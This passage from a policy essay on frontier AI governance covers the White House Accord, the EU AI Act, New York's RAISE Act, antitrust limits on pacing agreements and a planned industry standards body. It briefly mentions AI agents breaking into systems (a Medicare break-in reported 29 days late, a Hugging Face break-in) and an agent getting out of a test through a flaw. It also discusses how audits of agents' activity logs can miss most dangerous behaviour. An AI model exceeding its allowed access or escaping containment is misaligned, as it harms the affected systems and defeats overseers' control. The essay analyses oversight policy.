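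Some people think that pauses by American companies, even joint ones, would be much too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step forward but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead is much shorter than that. He favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing anyway, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing.

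Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes developers can build it safely. He and Lifland therefore disagree mainly about how much time safety work needs. Pauses shared among a few American companies could provide a useful part of that time if a year or two is enough. If the work takes much longer, those companies would use up their lead before finishing it, even if they all kept to the pauses.

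## Whether law and outside auditors could replace the norms

A developer that pauses voluntarily can resume at any time. A law could forbid that and set fines for violations, and if audits were cheap, a regulator could afford to check often. Developers would then have less reason to care what they expect of one another. In late 2026 the US government relied mainly on a voluntary accord, while the European Union and New York had passed binding rules. The three leading developers were also planning their own private regulator.

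### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company promised four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

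The auditor has to judge whether the controls are "operating as intended", which means comparing a company's conduct with the company's own plan. If a developer plans to review 1% of its agents' activity logs and does so, the auditor can pass it, even if the dangerous behaviour is in the other 99%.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets up no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. Six companies could each hire a different auditor with its own methods, so a developer couldn't compare the auditors' findings to judge whether its rivals were being Careful. It might not even see those findings, because under the four layers the auditor's report goes to the board and not to rivals or the public.

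On 3 December the companies agreed on dates with members of Trump's AI task force. According to the White House statement that CNA reported, by 31 December they will form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how they will put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, so an auditor could start work a month before the standards exist. The companies say only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January.

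A company that misses these dates breaks no law. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the Accord "nonbinding" but says the December meeting "adds heft" to it. Trump calls the Accord "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. In early October, El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing giving the task force a role in enforcing the pledge.

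A public promise can still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated breaking a published privacy promise as deceiving consumers. It might take the same view of a company that advertised compliance with the Accord but secretly skipped the audit. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, helps lead the task force.

The Accord therefore makes part of shared evaluation more formal, but its four layers don't cover release dates or pacing, and Gan expects its audits to leave the race unchanged. It also relies on a cooperation norm, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. The heads of two large companies, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

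### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Accord each company hires its own auditor, who may want the company to renew the contract. An experiment on pollution suggests that this matters a good deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to have outside auditors measure their emissions. The plants normally chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone else recheck some of the readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

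Rechecking an AI auditor's work would be harder than rechecking a pollution auditor's, because few safety judgements have a correct value in the way a chimney's emissions do. But six companies could pay into a central fund and be assigned auditors at random for almost no extra cost. This would address much of the complaint that evaluators have other business with the developers they assess.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with the auditor's position in other ways. AB 1405 would have AI auditors register with the state, which would also collect reports of their misconduct. SB 813, in its original form, would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would gain a defence against lawsuits over injuries its model caused. This encourages inspection with a reward rather than fines. But developers would want the most lenient certifier,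 so the state would have to withdraw its approval from bodies that certified too easily.

### Binding rules in Europe and New York

The EU's AI Act has much stronger penalties than the Accord. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers have to test these models, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. It can restrict a model's sale in Europe or have the developer withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

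New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and publish how they manage severe risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

A deadline like New York's could have shortened some of the delays in 2026. If the Medicare break-in had counted as a serious incident under a 72-hour rule, OpenAI would have had three days to report it, rather than the 29 it took. But the rule would not have made OpenAI find the break-in sooner, and the report would have gone to officials in New York, not to Medicare or to other developers running similar agents.

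Cheap audits can't make up for a fine that is too small. In the earlier example of three developers, one gained $5 billion overall by releasing a model early. If that developer had a turnover of $50 billion, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion and the largest New York fine $3 million. The developer would still profit from the early release even if both regulators were certain to catch it. The EU's more serious threat is to order the model off the European market, which would hurt the developer far more than a fine. But the Commission would need good evidence before doing this to a major company, and the model could stay on sale everywhere else.

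### What Washington has and has not done

Congress was discussing at least two broader proposals in September 2026. Asianet Newsable, relaying Bloomberg and Reuters, reports that OpenAI supports a federal framework from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. OpenAI is also open to a Senate proposal by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The senators were negotiating a bill to require safeguards from developers of advanced models and give the government a role in testing and oversight. Such a bill would do more than the Accord to replace shared evaluation, because developers could not refuse the tests.

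Trump had ruled out federal AI regulation by October, according to El Cronista. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball interprets the Accord as a decision to stick to self-regulation. The Accord leaves open the possibility of later legislation or regulation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to complete its work. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force has asked the president's science advisers to evaluate three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". Any law based on the task force's findings will come later.

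Officials already have some access to unreleased models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which will evaluate them before public release (GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). This comes closer to controlling when models are released than the Accord does, but an agreement to share a model doesn't alone give the government the power to delay it. In August the White House also met the large developers about rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes the resulting secrecy. Smaller developers can't follow rules they can't read, or tell whether their larger rivals are following them.

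### Why antitrust law treats a warning and a slowdown differently

Some cooperation norms could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. If an agreement only fixes prices or limits output, courts hold it illegal *per se*, without examining its effects. They judge other collaborations by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

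The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output. Companies that promise to slow down together are in a much weaker legal position than companies that fund safety research together but each set their own timetable.

A safety motive might not protect a pacing agreement from antitrust law. In the 1970s an association of American engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), because the Sherman Act does not let competitors argue that competition itself is unreasonable. A pacing agreement would rest on a similar claim, that competition makes AI dangerous.

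Sharing information about technical threats is safer because it need not reduce competition. The Justice Department and the FTC said in a 2014 policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. As Mondaq explains, the statement covers technical details such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, but not prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. If Google tells OpenAI which flaw let an agent out of a test, both can repair their tests and keep competing. But OpenAI would have less reason to hurry if it learned from Google that Google's next model won't be ready until summer.

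Amodei accepts that pacing has this problem, and in a footnote to his September essay he suggests government mediation or "waivers of antitrust restrictions". A few days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver. Both can be right, because the talks appeared to be about cooperation on safety, not a general slowdown.

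Ferguson opposes an antitrust waiver, and Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves enough room for safety work. Woodward told the laboratories that anyone with a concern "would get a meeting". The department was reportedly considering new guidance, and companies can already ask it to review a specific plan.

Guidance affects whom the agencies pursue, but it doesn't stop private plaintiffs, such as the four AI users who sued in September. Customers who won an antitrust case over a joint delay would normally collect three times their losses. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act can reduce this to the actual loss for joint research projects that companies report to the government. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for pacing.

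In September, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. By mid-month it was part of the annual defence bill, Bloomberg reported, citing a person familiar with the matter. It will take effect only if it remains in the version that Congress passes and the president signs. Even then, it would protect the norm of information sharing but leave agreements on pace and release dates as risky as before.

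Antitrust law also makes pacing harder to verify. To reassure Anthropic that OpenAI was keeping to a slower pace, an evaluator might have to disclose how much OpenAI was training and how far it had got. That is close to the strategic information the 2014 statement does not cover. Reporting only whether OpenAI was above or below an agreed limit would reveal less, but a court might object to the limit itself.

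Each developer may still decide on its own to slow down, even while watching whether its rivals do the same. Under American law, similar conduct does not count as an agreement without evidence that the companies agreed. A norm based only on expectations could therefore survive where a signed pacing pact would not. The norm would be fragile, though, because promises that make it more reliable could also help a plaintiff prove a pact.

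### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed a regulator tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In mid-September they were still considering such a body, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). About a week later, The Information reported that they were going ahead without government oversight. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

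These reports describe an organisation that was still being planned. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and had considered several well-known people as chief executive. The organisation would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The reports do not describe any enforcement powers. The Accord's signatories have to hire auditors by 31 December, so they may well do so before anyone is ready to certify auditors.

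The Standards Authority is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Both are private, but the law gives FINRA much of its strength. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules, and a broker that FINRA expels can't carry on that business. The Standards Authority couldn't stop a developer it expelled from releasing its next model.

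The rules of such a body could fall between a norm and a law. If its members signed a contract that let it fine them, it could collect the fines through the courts, but a company could avoid this by not joining. Without such a contract, its rules would only be cooperation norms, even if it had an office and staff.

Federal oversight would also have helped developers defend against antitrust claims. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let the exchange's members fix their commissions because Congress had put the SEC in charge of supervising those rates. Three leading developers that set release standards together without federal supervision have no such protection if a smaller rival complains that the standards kept its model off the market.

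| Instrument | What it checks | Who checks | Penalty | Norms it overlaps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Whether a company's own controls work | Internal team, hired auditor, board committee | None of its own | Part of shared evaluation |
| EU AI Act | Model tests, safeguards and incident reports | European Commission, with outside experts | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or withdrawal of the model | Shared evaluation, information sharing, and release if the Commission intervenes |
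| RAISE Act | Published safety plans and incident reports | New York State | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Information sharing |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Tests before release, incident reports and auditors' qualifications | The body itself and certified auditors | Not yet set out | Shared evaluation, information sharing |

### What a law would still need from developers

Law helps most with companies that would never keep a norm. A federal limit on training would bind Microsoft, newcomers that had promised nothing, and developers that regretted their promises. It would also remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. A law may therefore be the only secure form of agreement on pacing among American developers, and cheap audits would make it practical to enforce.

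The limit would still stop at the border. The EU can regulate American companies only because they sell in Europe, and a Chinese developer with no American customers has little to fear from the US government. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to use his country's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to build a regulatory coalition of willing countries. But he had yet to outline his ideas when King Charles launched a set of AI principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, with executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attending. The National reports that under the principles, developers and the companies that deploy their models should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but that they were not designed to shape regulation. Companies in any country can easily adopt the principles because they require so little.

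Laws also lag behind the technology. The Hugging Face break-in fell below California's reporting threshold. Legislators can lower a threshold after an accident shows it was too high, but until they do, other developers hear of similar accidents only if someone tells them voluntarily. Near misses would be even harder to cover by law, because a rule broad enough to catch them all could overwhelm the regulator with reports of trivial faults.

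Regulators also rely on developers to learn what to require. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, has pointed to finance, where the Federal Reserve and the SEC worked out risk models with the industry. A regulator could write every known safety test into law and pay auditors to run them, but models improve and testers find new ways for them to fail. OpenAI and Anthropic found when they tested each other's models that developers think of different things to look for. If developers stopped sharing these ideas, auditors could enforce last year's tests at little cost and still miss problems that had emerged since.
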